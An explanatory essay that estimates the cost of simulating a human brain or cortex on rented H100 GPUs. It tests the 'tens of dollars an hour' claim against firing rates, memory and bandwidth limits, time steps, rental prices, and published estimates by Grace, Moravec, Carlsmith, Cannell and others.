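# Could a human brain be simulated on rented computers for tens of dollars an hour?

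## What is being priced, and in what units?

Some writers on AI forecasting argue that cloud hardware could already run a simulated human brain, or at least its cortex, for tens of dollars an hour. They reach this figure by counting the repeated blocks of cells in the cortex, estimating the arithmetic needed to simulate the cells in each block, and dividing the total by how much arithmetic a rented processor can do.

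Forecasters care about the number because the brain was for a long time the only working example of human-level intelligence, so its computing power was the obvious benchmark for the hardware AI would need. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Bostrom compared estimates of the brain's processing power with the growth of computer hardware to forecast when machines might catch up. Grace (2015), at the forecasting research group AI Impacts, turned the comparison into a price. Grace converted an estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec to about 30 trillion FLOP/s (floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps, per second) and found that running a brain would cost around $3 an hour. Grace noted that if Moravec's estimate, the conversion and the prices were all right, and the main obstacle to AI was computing power rather than the lack of the right programs, then "we would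 already be in the robot revolution." There was no robot revolution in 2015, so at least one of those conditions was false, but we can't tell which from the $3 figure.

Others have started from the same comparison and reached quite different conclusions. Aspden (2012) compared the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections with the billion transistors on a commercial processor, found computers short by a factor of 100,000, and then gave the slowness of neurons as a reason to reconsider. Dettmers (2015) argued that a single neuron processes information much as a whole image-recognition network does, estimated the brain's computing power on that basis, and concluded that a technological singularity (a runaway acceleration of technology) was unlikely this century. Most of this disagreement comes from different views of what a computer would have to compute, since it is too wide for chip prices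 to explain.

### Neurons, synapses and the cortex

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its signals. A neuron signals by firing a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down its output fibre. Its firing rate is the number of spikes it sends per second, in hertz (Hz). Spikes affect other neurons through synapses, which differ in strength and change as the brain learns. Estimates of the number of synapses range from about 100 trillion to 170 trillion, or roughly 1,200 to 2,000 per neuron on average. A model that stores a separate strength for every synapse therefore has to track far more synapses than neurons.

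About 16 billion of the neurons are in the neocortex, usually called just the cortex, which is the folded outer sheet of the brain. Language, planning and most of perception depend on it. Most of the other 70 billion are in the cerebellum, at the back of the head, which is best known for helping to coordinate movement. An estimate for the cortex alone therefore leaves out more than four fifths of the neurons, but a smaller share of the synapses, because the typical cerebellar neuron is tiny and receives only a handful of them.

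Many neuroscientists describe the neocortex as a sheet of cortical columns, which are small vertical blocks of tissue with a broadly similar layout. Each column contains many minicolumns, thinner strands of about 100 neurons. This description is convenient for a cost estimate, because one can price a single column and multiply by the number of columns. That number depends on how large a column is, and neuroscientists do not agree on the size.

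### Three different things to put a price on

"Running a human brain" can mean emulating a particular person's brain, simulating brain tissue of a generic human kind, or running any program that can do what people do. Their costs have little to do with each other, and people often switch between these meanings when making estimates.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines an emulation as a model that matches a system's outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biophysical detail. The report contrasts this with a language model trained on someone's diary, which may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well but, when asked about a childhood memory that is not in the diary, will most likely make one up. A true emulation would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none. A whole-brain emulation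 of a particular person, in this sense, needs that person's connectome, the complete map of which neurons connect to which, and a good deal of information about what the connections do.

The hourly rent doesn't include the cost of mapping a brain. Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, counts eleven organisms whose brain wiring has been fully mapped, nine of them worms and two of them fruit flies. He estimates that mapping costs about $100 per neuron for small animals and more than $1,000 per neuron for mice. At the mouse rate, mapping a human brain would cost over $86 trillion. This is a naive extrapolation, and the cost per neuron has already fallen far below the $16,500 that Zanichelli and colleagues estimate for the original worm map. Still, nobody has the data for a human brain, and Schons considers it entirely unclear how accurate a model would have to be to preserve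 someone's identity. Until that is known, nobody can say what the program would have to compute, and therefore what it would cost to run.

Simulating generic tissue is a more modest goal. A researcher can build a network with realistic numbers of neurons, realistic cell types and statistically plausible wiring, without copying any particular person's brain. People have measured how much such a network costs per hour to run. Whether it would think or do anything useful is a separate question, and it is not obviously worth tens of dollars an hour to anyone except a neuroscientist.

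One could also price functional equivalence, which means matching what a brain can do without copying how its cells do it. Schons notes that large language models already surpass people at many cognitive tasks with an architecture that has very little in common with brain tissue. AI companies sell this kind of ability by the token, a fragment of text, but token prices don't simply follow hardware prices. In *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, Phillips (2026) reported at the end of November that token prices had plunged during the year while the cost of renting processors rose, and attributed the drop in token prices to cheaper open-source models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

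Inconsistent use of the word "simulation" adds to the confusion. Zanichelli and colleagues reserve it for a model that matches outputs without reproducing the internal dynamics that produce them. By that definition, ChatGPT is a simulation. They acknowledge that many people use "simulation" and "emulation" interchangeably, and researchers who run models of brain tissue commonly call those simulations too. Below, "simulation" means a running model of brain tissue, and "functionally equivalent" describes a program that only matches the brain's abilities.

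The question's wording suggests that "tens of dollars an hour" is the price of simulating brain tissue. But an estimate that counts only the useful computation each column seems to perform, and not the computation needed to imitate its cells, is pricing functional equivalence. That may be reasonable, but it needs a different defence, because it assumes that somebody could write a program that does the same useful work without imitating the cells.

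### What a rented processor supplies

The processors in question are GPUs, chips that carry out very large numbers of arithmetic steps in parallel. Companies designed them for graphics and now sell them mostly for AI. Someone who rents one gets three things at once:

- arithmetic, in FLOP/s
- memory capacity, which is how many bytes the processor can hold ready for use
- memory bandwidth, which is how many bytes per second it can read from or write to that memory

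Rented cards come with memory and arithmetic units in fixed proportions. A customer who needs a lot of memory but little arithmetic has to rent enough cards to hold the data, and so pays for arithmetic units that sit idle. The bill therefore depends on whichever resource runs out first.

All the worked calculations assume an Nvidia H100, which has a speed of 67 trillion FLOP/s for general arithmetic, 80 GB of memory and 3 TB/s of bandwidth, and rents for $2 an hour. The 67 trillion is a peak that real programs seldom reach. The chip is more than ten times faster at the low-precision matrix multiplications that make up most of the computation in modern AI, but simulating spiking neurons mostly involves other kinds of work.

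A mouse brain shows how uneven the demands can be. It has about 70 million neurons, and Schons gives 1 to 10 million operations per second and 1 to 100 KB of memory for a digital neuron with its synapses. If we take the top of both ranges, count each operation as one FLOP, and assume the program reads all of its data once per millisecond of brain time, the demands are as follows.

| Resource | One card supplies | The mouse model needs | Cards |
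|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67 trillion FLOP/s | 700 trillion FLOP/s | 11 |
| Memory capacity | 80 GB | 7,000 GB | 88 |
| Memory bandwidth | 3 TB/s | 7,000 TB/s | about 2,300 |

Renting enough hardware to do this mouse's arithmetic costs $22 an hour, but storing the model costs $176 an hour and running it in real time costs more than $4,600. The bandwidth row is close to a worst case, since a well-written program can skip inactive synapses. At the bottom of Schons's memory range, the whole model fits on a single card. Even with these adjustments, arithmetic may well be the resource that matters least, though most of the famous estimates of the brain's computing power are estimates of arithmetic.

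Once a model spreads over many cards, the links between them become a fourth limit. An H100 can exchange data with its neighbours at about 0.9 TB/s, less than a third of the speed at which it reads its own memory, and links between machines are slower still. Zanichelli and colleagues judge that the main hardware bottlenecks for simulations the size of a mammal's brain are now memory capacity and the bandwidth of these links, rather than processing power.

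### What the cards rent for in late 2026

Two dollars an hour is on the cheap side for an H100. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of actual transactions at neoclouds (smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) stood at $2.74, while the median of 36 advertised rates was $3.53. Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (2026), written for a company that rents out GPUs and updated in November, gives on-demand rates from $2 to $12 an hour, with most single cards between $2 and $7. Customers who accept that the provider may interrupt them can sometimes pay less than $2.

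Newer cards cost more. The Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reported early September prices from Ornn, a trading platform for computing time: $3.28 an hour for the H100, $4.56 for its successor, the H200, and $6.75 for the more recent B200. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but 141 GB of memory instead of 80, so customers were paying 39% more largely for extra memory and bandwidth.

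Four-year-old chips usually get cheaper, and for a while the H100 did. Its composite price fell from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to $2.84 in October 2025, according to the *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* from SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm. Then demand picked up. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that one-year contracts rose from a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, and that on-demand capacity sold out. Ornn's H100 price rose 22% in the month before 정's report. Rents can also drop quickly. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply.

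The $2 figure is a round number, close to what a one-year contract cost in the winter of 2025–26, and readers who prefer a current price can rescale the results. A result of $50 an hour becomes about $69 at the October transaction price and about $88 at the advertised median. These corrections are small compared with the disputes about neurons and columns, which can change an estimate by factors of a thousand. The H100 is a sensible unit because buyers and sellers already use it as one. CME Group (2026), which runs derivatives exchanges, announced plans in August for futures contracts that each represent a month's rent of an H100, subject to regulatory review.

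The price also limits the hardware, since "tens of dollars an hour" rents only 5 to 50 reference cards. Fifty cards supply about 3.4 quadrillion FLOP/s and 4 TB of memory, or roughly 210,000 operations per second and 250 bytes for each neuron of the neocortex, with nothing left for the rest of the brain. Schons's ranges for a digital neuron start at a million operations per second and 1 KB. Simulating even the cortex alone would therefore require neurons that use four to five times less arithmetic and memory than the low end of current practice. At the high end, the shortfall is about 50-fold in arithmetic and 400-fold in memory.

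### An hour of computing and an hour of brain time

Cloud companies charge for hours of computing. What a buyer presumably wants is hours of brain activity, and the two are equal only if the simulation runs in real time. The slowdown factor is computer time divided by simulated time. With a factor of 65, one hour of brain activity takes 65 hours of computing, so a simulation that fits on a single reference card costs $2 per hour of computing and $130 per hour of brain time. In general:

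price per simulated hour = number of cards × hourly rent × slowdown factor

The formula shows how the mouse model above can run on fewer than 2,300 cards. Eighty-eight cards are enough to store it. Each card takes about 27 milliseconds to read its full memory once, and if it has to do that for every millisecond of brain time, the slowdown factor is about 27. The rent is still $176 for each hour of computing, but an hour of mouse activity costs around $4,700, almost exactly what it would cost to run in real time on the larger set of cards. When arithmetic or memory bandwidth is the limit, a buyer can rent more cards or wait longer, and the price per simulated hour barely changes. Memory capacity does not allow the same trade, since a model that does not fit on the cards can run only by fetching data from much slower storage.

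The trade also fails when GPUs spend their time waiting for one another. Schons describes a test of a basic human-scale brain model on about 14,000 GPUs that ran 120 times slower than real time. The connections between the GPUs limited the speed, so renting more GPUs would not necessarily have helped.

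## How does the sum come to tens of dollars an hour?

People make the column argument mostly in blog posts and forum threads. The inputs vary from one writer to the next, but the form is much the same:

price per hour = columns × neurons per column × operations per neuron per second ÷ speed of one card × hourly rent of one card

The buyer rents enough cards to keep up with the brain in real time, so the slowdown factor is 1.

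### The column sum, worked through

The following version is a reconstruction from commonly quoted values, rather than any one author's calculation. It covers the neocortex only.

- 150,000 columns × 100,000 neurons = 15 billion neurons
- 15 billion neurons × 7,000 synapses each = 105 trillion synapses
- 105 trillion synapses × 5 spikes a second × 1 operation per spike = 525 trillion FLOP/s
- 525 trillion ÷ 67 trillion = 7.8, so 8 reference cards
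- 8 cards × $2 = $16 an hour

Jeff Hawkins, a co-founder of the brain-research company Numenta, popularised the figure of 150,000 columns. The human cortex has an area of roughly 1,500 square centimetres, so columns of one square millimetre each would divide it into 150,000 pieces. Having 100,000 neurons in each column then gives roughly the right total for the cortex. The columns make the sum easy to picture, but they don't affect the price in this version. If they were half the size, there would be twice as many with half the neurons each, and the answer would still be $16.

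The low price comes from the third line. When a spike reaches a synapse, the program adds the synapse's strength to a running total for the receiving neuron. The sum counts only this addition, as one operation. With 7,000 synapses and five spikes a second, a neuron needs 35,000 operations a second, which is very little for a modern chip. One reference card could handle about 19,000 columns, and a single column would cost around a hundredth of a cent an hour.

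Schons's range for a digital neuron is about 30 to 300 times higher than 35,000 operations a second, so the $16 covers only the simplest possible model of the tissue, run by a perfectly efficient program.

Many writers instead use 10¹⁵ (a quadrillion) FLOP/s, the central figure Joe Carlsmith reached in Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* after consulting more than 30 experts. That takes 15 reference cards and costs $30 an hour. At October's transaction price of $2.74 per card per hour, the earlier result becomes about $22 an hour and this one about $41. Anyone who accepts these inputs therefore gets tens of dollars an hour at current rents.

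The formula only multiplies and divides, so if any input is off by some factor, the price is off by the same factor. The examples below change one input at a time and keep the rest fixed.

| Change to the sum | Cards | Price per hour |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 8 | $16 |
| Neurons fire once a second instead of five times | 2 | $4 |
| Neurons fire 200 times a second | 314 | $628 |
| Each spike costs 10 operations per synapse | 79 | $158 |
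| Each neuron takes 1 million operations a second | 224 | $448 |
| The program reaches 5% of the card's peak speed | 157 | $314 |

The simulation would cost tens of dollars an hour, meaning between $10 and $100, only if the cortex needs between about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ and 3.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. That range is fairly narrow, given that published estimates of the computation needed differ by many powers of ten. If everything else in the sum is right, the average neuron must fire between 3 and 32 times a second for the computation to fall within that range.

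### What a brain cost in 2015

The $3 an hour that Grace calculated in 2015 came from a different route, which did not count synapses at all. Hans Moravec had compared the retina with computer-vision programs that do a similar job, and scaled the result up to the size of the brain. This gave 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second. An instruction isn't quite a floating-point operation, so Grace converted the figure with an empirical formula from a 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom:

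MFLOPS = 2.3 × MIPS^0.89

MFLOPS here means millions of FLOP/s. Applying the formula to Moravec's number gives 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Grace put the price of computing at about $10⁻¹³ an hour per FLOP/s, and multiplying the two gives $3 an hour.

Grace also priced some much larger estimates of the brain's computing power. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had suggested that 10¹⁶ calculations a second would be enough to match human intelligence functionally, which Grace priced at about $1,000 an hour. Sandberg and Bostrom had estimated the computing power needed to emulate a brain at several levels of biological detail. A network of spiking neurons needed 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which would cost $100,000 an hour. Including the cells' electrical behaviour raised the price to $1 billion an hour, and including their chemistry raised it to $1 trillion.

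AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* (July 2015) uses estimates of the brain's computation that run from 10¹³·⁵ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s. It spreads a purchase price of about $3 per billion FLOP/s over five years of use, which gives a cost of between $2 an hour and $700 billion an hour. On reference cards, the range would run from about $1 an hour to about $300 billion. Tens of dollars an hour is near the bottom of this range. It could still be right, because the top is for simulating a cell's chemistry, and few people think that intelligence requires this. But anyone who quotes the low figure is assuming that much of the biology doesn't matter.

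Cheaper chips explain less of the low price than one might expect. Grace relied on a trend in which computing became ten times cheaper roughly every four years. If that trend had continued, the price would have fallen about 800-fold by now. The reference card supplies general arithmetic at about $3 × 10⁻¹⁴ per FLOP/s for an hour, which is only about three times cheaper than Grace's figure. This comparison somewhat understates the improvement, because rent also covers electricity, buildings and the cloud company's profit, which a purchase price leaves out, and because the figure ignores the card's faster low-precision arithmetic. Even with a generous allowance for both, the price has fallen far less than 800-fold.

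Grace's extrapolation implies that, from 2027, Sandberg and Bostrom's spiking network would compete with a human paid $100 an hour, but on reference cards it would cost about $30,000 an hour. Simulating a brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would have cost $100 an hour at Grace's 2015 price and costs $30 now, so anyone who believed the low brain estimates could have made almost the same claim eleven years ago.

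People pay attention to a price of tens of dollars an hour because that is roughly where employers would start to care about a machine that could do a professional's job. Grace noted that a computer that lasts three years and replaces a worker paid $50 an hour should be worth around $1 million. Spread over three years of continuous running, that is $38 an hour. Moravec was much stricter, and thought human-like machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. Grace found this puzzling, because a $1,000 machine working 40 hours a week for a few years would cost about 16 cents an hour and could earn several hundred times more.

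### A hundred dollars an hour, if you buy a hundred brains

Jacob Cannell, who writes about brain-inspired AI, suggested in 2015 that about 1,000 GPUs of the time could run a human-level AI with the right software, which nobody had. At roughly $0.10 an hour per GPU, this came to about $100 an hour.

The ten cents was the hourly cost of buying a gaming card and running it in one's own data centre, at about $1,000 per card per year. Cannell had previously used $1 an hour, a figure remembered from Amazon's cloud prices that may have been out of date. At that rate the same AI would have cost $1,000 an hour, so the choice between owning and renting affected the estimate as much as a disagreement about neurons.

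How Cannell arrived at 1,000 GPUs is more important. In the discussion that followed, he described a high-end GPU that performs 1 trillion FLOP/s. It could use all of its arithmetic capacity by running 100 copies of a network with a billion synapses, each updating 10 times a second. A single copy would update about 50 times a second and use only 5% of that capacity. The difference comes from memory, because a GPU running many copies fetches a synapse's strength once and uses it for all of them, whereas a GPU running one copy spends most of its time waiting for the next strength to arrive.

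For a realistic brain, Cannell suggested 10 trillion synapses updating 100 times a second. He thought this would take 100,000 GPUs running 100 copies at once, which gives the headline estimate of 1,000 GPUs per brain. The price of $100 an hour per brain therefore required running at least 100 brains, for a total of $10,000 an hour. Cannell described the machine needed as larger than the biggest supercomputers of 2015 and probably too large for its GPUs to work together efficiently.

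The discount might help a company that needs 100 workers with identical training, but somebody who wants to emulate one particular person would have to pay close to full price. Even identical workers become more expensive if they learn different things on the job, because their synapses then have different strengths and the GPU can no longer fetch one value for all of them. The column sum doesn't account for this. If a lone copy on today's cards also used only 5% of their arithmetic capacity, the $16 would become $314, as in the table above. The 5% is a rough figure for 2015 hardware, however, and could easily be too high or too low.

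### Twenty million dollars and a power bill

George Hotz, a programmer known for hacking the iPhone and founding a self-driving company, started from a very similar point but got a far higher price. Writing as geohot (2020) in *a silicon person*, he said that "a neuron is an accumulator, and a synapse is a multiplier." On this view, each synapse is one stored number and one operation, as in the column sum.

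He took 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, and assumed that each synapse does one operation 200 times a second, which makes 20 quadrillion FLOP/s. The 200 is an estimate of the highest rate at which neurons fire, whereas the column sum uses an average of 5. That difference in rates accounts for nearly all of the 40-fold difference between the two totals.

Then he added the computing needed for learning. Training an artificial network involves a forward pass, which computes the output, and a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights and takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass. A brain that never stops learning needs both passes all the time, so the total rises to 60 quadrillion FLOP/s.

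So far the estimate is high, but not wildly so. Geohot had in mind Nvidia's A100 chip, which has an advertised speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, and 193 of them would supply the arithmetic. But he pointed out that a brain simulation can't use most of that speed, because each synapse has its own strength and the chip has to fetch a new number from memory for every operation. The A100's memory can supply only enough numbers for about 1 trillion operations a second, so he counted each GPU as 1 trillion FLOP/s. He then adjusted for learning, which mainly requires reading and writing each strength once, and settled on 40,000 GPUs.

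The 40,000 GPUs would cost $500 million at Nvidia's price of $12,500 each. He thought the parts were worth about $500 per GPU, including a share of the machine around it, so the hardware would cost $20 million for someone who could get it made at cost. Electricity would cost $1,600 an hour at 400 watts per GPU.

Spreading the hardware cost over five years, as AI Impacts did, makes this comparable to a rental price. The $20 million then adds about $460 an hour, bringing the total to just over $2,000 an hour. At Nvidia's price, the total is about $13,000 an hour.

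If he had ignored memory and bought only the 193 GPUs, they would have cost about $63 an hour at Nvidia's full price, spread over five years of use and including electricity. The difference between $63 and $13,000 doesn't come from any assumption about neuroscience. So even an estimate that assumes constant learning and the maximum firing rate for every neuron comes to tens of dollars an hour, if it counts only the cost of arithmetic and assumes the chips run at their advertised speed.

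### Prices for programs built out of columns

The estimates so far come from multiplying numbers about the brain and aren't based on any program. Some followers of Hawkins have tried to work out what it would take to run column-based programs at human scale.

In *Distributed HTM?*, a thread on Numenta's forum, a contributor proposed hardware for hierarchical temporal memory, Numenta's algorithm modelled on the layers of the cortex. The system would have 100 million minicolumns of 120 cells each, with up to 512 connections per cell. The contributor calculated that it would need 7.3 TB of memory, which fits into two large servers with ordinary processors at up to $95,000 each. Spread over five years, $190,000 is a little more than $4 an hour before electricity.

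The memory figure looks too low. The plan has 6.1 trillion connections, and if each takes the four bytes that the design implies, they fill almost 25 TB. The plan would then need seven servers instead of two, at about $15 an hour. That is almost the same as the column sum, but the match is a coincidence and offers little reassurance. With 7,000 connections per cell instead of 512, the plan would need 84 servers and about $180 an hour. Nobody in the thread had run it at close to this size, and other contributors doubted that it would be fast, since this kind of program spends its time on memory access and on keeping processors in step.

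A master's student at ETH Zurich went further and built a prototype, described in *A Thousand Brains on a Thousand Chips* (2026). It is made of "learning modules", each of which represents a cortical column. The tests went up to 2,500 modules, roughly the scale of a cat's cortex. A system on the scale of the human cortex would have 200,000 modules and need about 600 TB of memory.

Holding 600 TB would take 7,500 reference cards, at $15,000 an hour, though nobody would choose to run it that way. The thesis finds GPUs a poor fit because they work well when they can use each weight many times, and here every module has its own weights. Cannell's discount needed 100 copies for much the same reason. The student expects clusters of ordinary processors to reach human scale without an outrageous number of machines, but gives no price per hour. The 600 TB figure applies to this one design, not to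 every program that works like a cortex, and nobody has shown that this design, at full size, would do what a human cortex does.

Still, this is the most direct evidence available on what happens when someone implements the column idea in software. The student sized the human-scale system by how much memory it would need. The difficulty was getting data to the processors fast enough, and the arithmetic was hardly an issue.

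### Why the sums land close together

The separate estimates agree, but that may not be evidence that they are right. Here they are side by side, all repriced for reference cards and to count only arithmetic.

| Estimate of the brain | FLOP/s | Author's price per hour | Price on reference cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, priced by Grace | 3 × 10¹³ | $3 | $0.90 |
| Column sum | 5 × 10¹⁴ | – | $16 |
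| Carlsmith | 10¹⁵ | – | $30 |
| Cannell | 10¹⁵ | $100 | $30 |
| Kurzweil, priced by Grace | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | $300 |
| geohot, before learning | 2 × 10¹⁶ | – | $600 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom's spiking network, priced by Grace | 10¹⁸ | $100,000 | $30,000 |

Three of the seven estimates are in the tens of dollars an hour, within a factor of two of one another. The other four differ from them by much more, so the agreement depends partly on which estimates people quote.

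The three estimates are also less independent than they look. Each is in effect a number of synapses, multiplied by how often a synapse is active and by a small number of operations each time. The number of synapses comes from the same few anatomical studies, and the operation count is a modelling choice made in similar ways in all three. Even geohot's estimate, which started from 100 billion neurons in the whole brain with 1,000 synapses each, has about 100 trillion synapses, practically the same as the column sum, which is based on 15 billion neurons in the cortex with 7,000 synapses each.

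Estimates can reach similar totals from very different inputs. Cannell's realistic brain had 10 trillion synapses updating 100 times a second, while the column sum has ten times as many synapses, each active a twentieth as often. At least one of these descriptions of the cortex must be badly wrong. The totals are within a factor of two only because the differences nearly cancel, so their agreement is little evidence that either is correct.

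Moravec's estimate is the only one with a separate basis, since Moravec based it on what a piece of the nervous system accomplishes rather than on a count of its parts. It is lower than the others, which gives some support to the view that tens of dollars is more than enough. But it assumes that the retina is typical of the brain and that the vision programs of Moravec's day matched the retina's performance.

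All of these prices also cover only arithmetic. A similar argument about a single graphics card shows how much this omission can matter. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI (2023)* gave a 75% probability that one high-end gaming GPU would be enough to run a human-level AI, assuming that its builders knew the right algorithm and had spent a few years making it efficient. A commenter accepted the figure of 10¹⁴ synapses but objected that one such card could not read them from memory fast enough, and that the job would take about 100 cards. In 2015, AI Impacts estimated that communication would cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour, compared with a lower bound of $2 an hour for arithmetic.

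A decent answer to this objection is that a better program might not need to store or move so much. If a compact program could do with far fewer numbers what a brain does with 100 trillion noisy, redundant synapses, it wouldn't need to match the brain's memory or traffic. Cannell thought that with very efficient future technology, 10¹³ operations a second might be enough, which would cost about 30 cents an hour on a reference card. But this is an argument about functional equivalence, and it also undermines the column sum, because there is no reason to count synapses if the program need not imitate them.

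### What still needs testing

The $16 depends on the following assumptions, some of which are much safer than others.

- **Firing.** An average neuron fires about five times a second, and the program does no work on a synapse between spikes.
- **Columns.** The columns are alike enough for one program to stand for all of them. The version that counts synapses doesn't need this, but a version that prices only the useful work of each column does.
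- **Detail.** One operation is enough to represent what a spike does at a synapse, and nothing else that happens inside a neuron needs computing.
- **Learning.** Synapses change at no extra cost. If learning triples the arithmetic, as geohot assumed, the price goes from $16 to $48.
- **Speed.** The cards run at their peak speed and never wait for data or for one another.
- **Storage.** The model fits on the cards that do its arithmetic. Eight reference cards hold 640 GB between them, which is about a twentieth of a bit for each of the 105 trillion synapses.
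- **Software.** Somebody has the program, along with the wiring and the synaptic strengths to load into it.

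## How much computing does the slowness of neurons save?

Few neurons fire more than a few hundred times a second, while a modern processor core runs at about two billion cycles a second. One core could therefore simulate many neurons in turn and return to the first before it fired again. Dividing 2 GHz by 200 Hz gives ten million neurons per core, so about 8,600 cores would be enough for a whole brain. The reference card looks even better. At 200 operations per neuron per second, its 67 trillion operations a second would cover 335 billion neurons, nearly four human brains, for $2 an hour.

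But this ratio allows only one operation for everything a neuron does in a two-hundredth of a second. If each neuron has 7,000 synapses and each synapse needs one operation per update, a core could simulate about 1,400 neurons instead of ten million.

Real programs simulate roughly that many neurons per core. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) reviews a decade of attempts to simulate the circuit beneath one square millimetre of cortical surface with its natural number of synapses. In one attempt, each core handled about 700 neurons and the simulation ran at about 1.5 times real speed, so a core could have simulated around 1,000 neurons in real time. The naive ratio is therefore too high by a factor of about 10,000.

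The slowness of neurons saves a lot of computing, but how much depends on whether the estimate uses a neuron's peak firing rate, its average firing rate, or how often a program has to update it.

### Peak rates and average rates

The fastest neurons in the human cortex are fast-spiking cells, which inhibit their neighbours. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2016), in *Firing Frequency Maxima of Fast-Spiking Neurons in Human, Monkey, and Mouse Neocortex*, recorded from 92 of these cells in tissue that surgeons had removed from 24 patients, injecting increasing current until the spikes began to shrink. On average, the cells sustained 338 spikes a second for half a second, and the shortest gap between two spikes corresponded to a rate of 453 spikes a second.

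These cells are at most about 40% of the cortex's inhibitory neurons, which are a minority of its neurons. Most of the rest are excitatory pyramidal cells, which are slower. In *High-frequency, high-intensity electrical stimulation selectively activates human fast-spiking interneurons*, human pyramidal cells could follow 20 electrical pulses a second but not 50 or 100.

Average rates are far lower than either, and the best argument for this comes from the brain's energy supply. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, worked out how many spikes the human cortex can afford, counting in molecules of ATP, the fuel that cells run on:

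- The cortex consumes enough glucose to make 3.4 × 10²¹ molecules of ATP a minute.
- About half of this, 1.7 × 10²¹, drives the pumps that move sodium and potassium across cell membranes.
- Keeping resting cells charged takes 1.3 × 10²¹ of the pumps' share, which leaves about 3.9 × 10²⁰ for spikes.
- Each spike costs the pumps 2.2 × 10⁹ molecules, so the cortex can afford about 3 billion spikes a second.
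- Shared among 19 billion neurons, that is 0.16 spikes per neuron per second.

Lennie then adjusted several inputs to the estimate so that each spike would take less energy, and still got only 0.94 spikes a second. AI Impacts' *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* concludes that cortical neurons are unlikely to average much more than one spike a second.

Electrode recordings give higher figures. Lennie mentions unpublished recordings from 230 neurons in the visual cortex of lightly anaesthetised macaques, which averaged 3 spikes a second. But he points out that active neurons are easier to find with an electrode, so such samples probably overrepresent them. Neurons in the model circuit that Senk and colleagues review also fire about 3 times a second, but those rates were chosen to be plausible.

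The column sum's five spikes a second therefore looks too high. By Lennie's best estimate, an average of 1.8 would make the cortex use more energy than the whole brain normally does. An average of 100 would raise the cortex's consumption 79-fold. Geohot used 200 in his estimate.

Lennie assumes more synapses per neuron than the column sum, 17,500 instead of 7,000, but still gets only 2,800 synaptic events per neuron per second, against 35,000. One reference card could do the additions for Lennie's entire cortex. People who quote tens of dollars an hour have been too cautious, at least on this input.

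### The time step

A program has to update a neuron more than once per spike, because it has to work out when the spike happens. Between spikes, a neuron's voltage rises with each excitatory input and then leaks away, so whether the neuron fires depends on how close together its inputs arrive. Most simulators track the voltage in small, fixed time steps. At each step, they calculate how fast the voltage is changing, update it, and check whether it has crossed the threshold for a spike. If the steps are too long, spikes come at the wrong times or not at all.

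Simulations usually update each neuron every 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 times a second. A neuron that fires once a second needs as many updates as one that fires 300 times.

The table below applies each of these speeds to the column sum, with its 105 trillion synapses and one operation per synapse per update.

| Speed used in the sum | Updates per second | Cards | Price per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
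| Average rate, Lennie's best estimate | 0.16 | 1 | $2 |
| Average rate, Lennie's generous estimate | 0.94 | 2 | $4 |
| Average rate in the circuit model | 3 | 5 | $10 |
| Average rate in the column sum | 5 | 8 | $16 |
| Sustained peak of fast-spiking cells | 338 | 530 | $1,060 |
| Time step of 0.1 ms | 10,000 | about 15,700 | about $31,000 |

The top and bottom rows describe the same tissue. The argument that neurons take little computing to simulate because they are slow assumes that a program can do its work when neurons spike rather than at every tick of the clock. This is largely true for synapses.

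### Updating synapses only when a spike arrives

An event-driven simulation leaves a synapse alone until a spike reaches it. This works because a synapse does something very predictable in between. In common models, each of its variables decays exponentially towards a resting value. If x is the distance from that value and τ is the time constant of the decay, then after a gap of Δt

x(t + Δt) = x(t) × e^(−Δt/τ)

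The program can therefore jump straight to the present in one calculation, however long the gap was.

A synapse model with three such variables lets a synapse weaken with use and recover. Updating it at every tick takes about 8 operations, or 80,000 FLOP/s per synapse at 10,000 ticks a second. An event-driven update takes roughly 100 operations, because it has to compute three exponentials at about 25 operations each, as well as apply the spike, pass on the current and look up the target. At one spike a second, that is 100 FLOP/s, or 800 times less. At three spikes a second the saving is about 270-fold, and it would disappear only if the average neuron fired 800 times a second.

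The saving is much smaller for a whole brain. The following figures assume 170 trillion synapses of this kind and 86 billion fairly detailed neurons, each of which needs 3.45 million FLOP/s and fires once per second on average.

| | Everything at every tick | Synapses only when spikes arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s |
| Neurons | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
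| Cards for the arithmetic | about 207,000 | about 4,700 |
| Price per hour | about $415,000 | about $9,400 |

The total amount of computing falls 44-fold. Neurons go from 2% of the work to about 95% of it, so even if synapses took no computing at all, the total would fall only 47-fold from the original.

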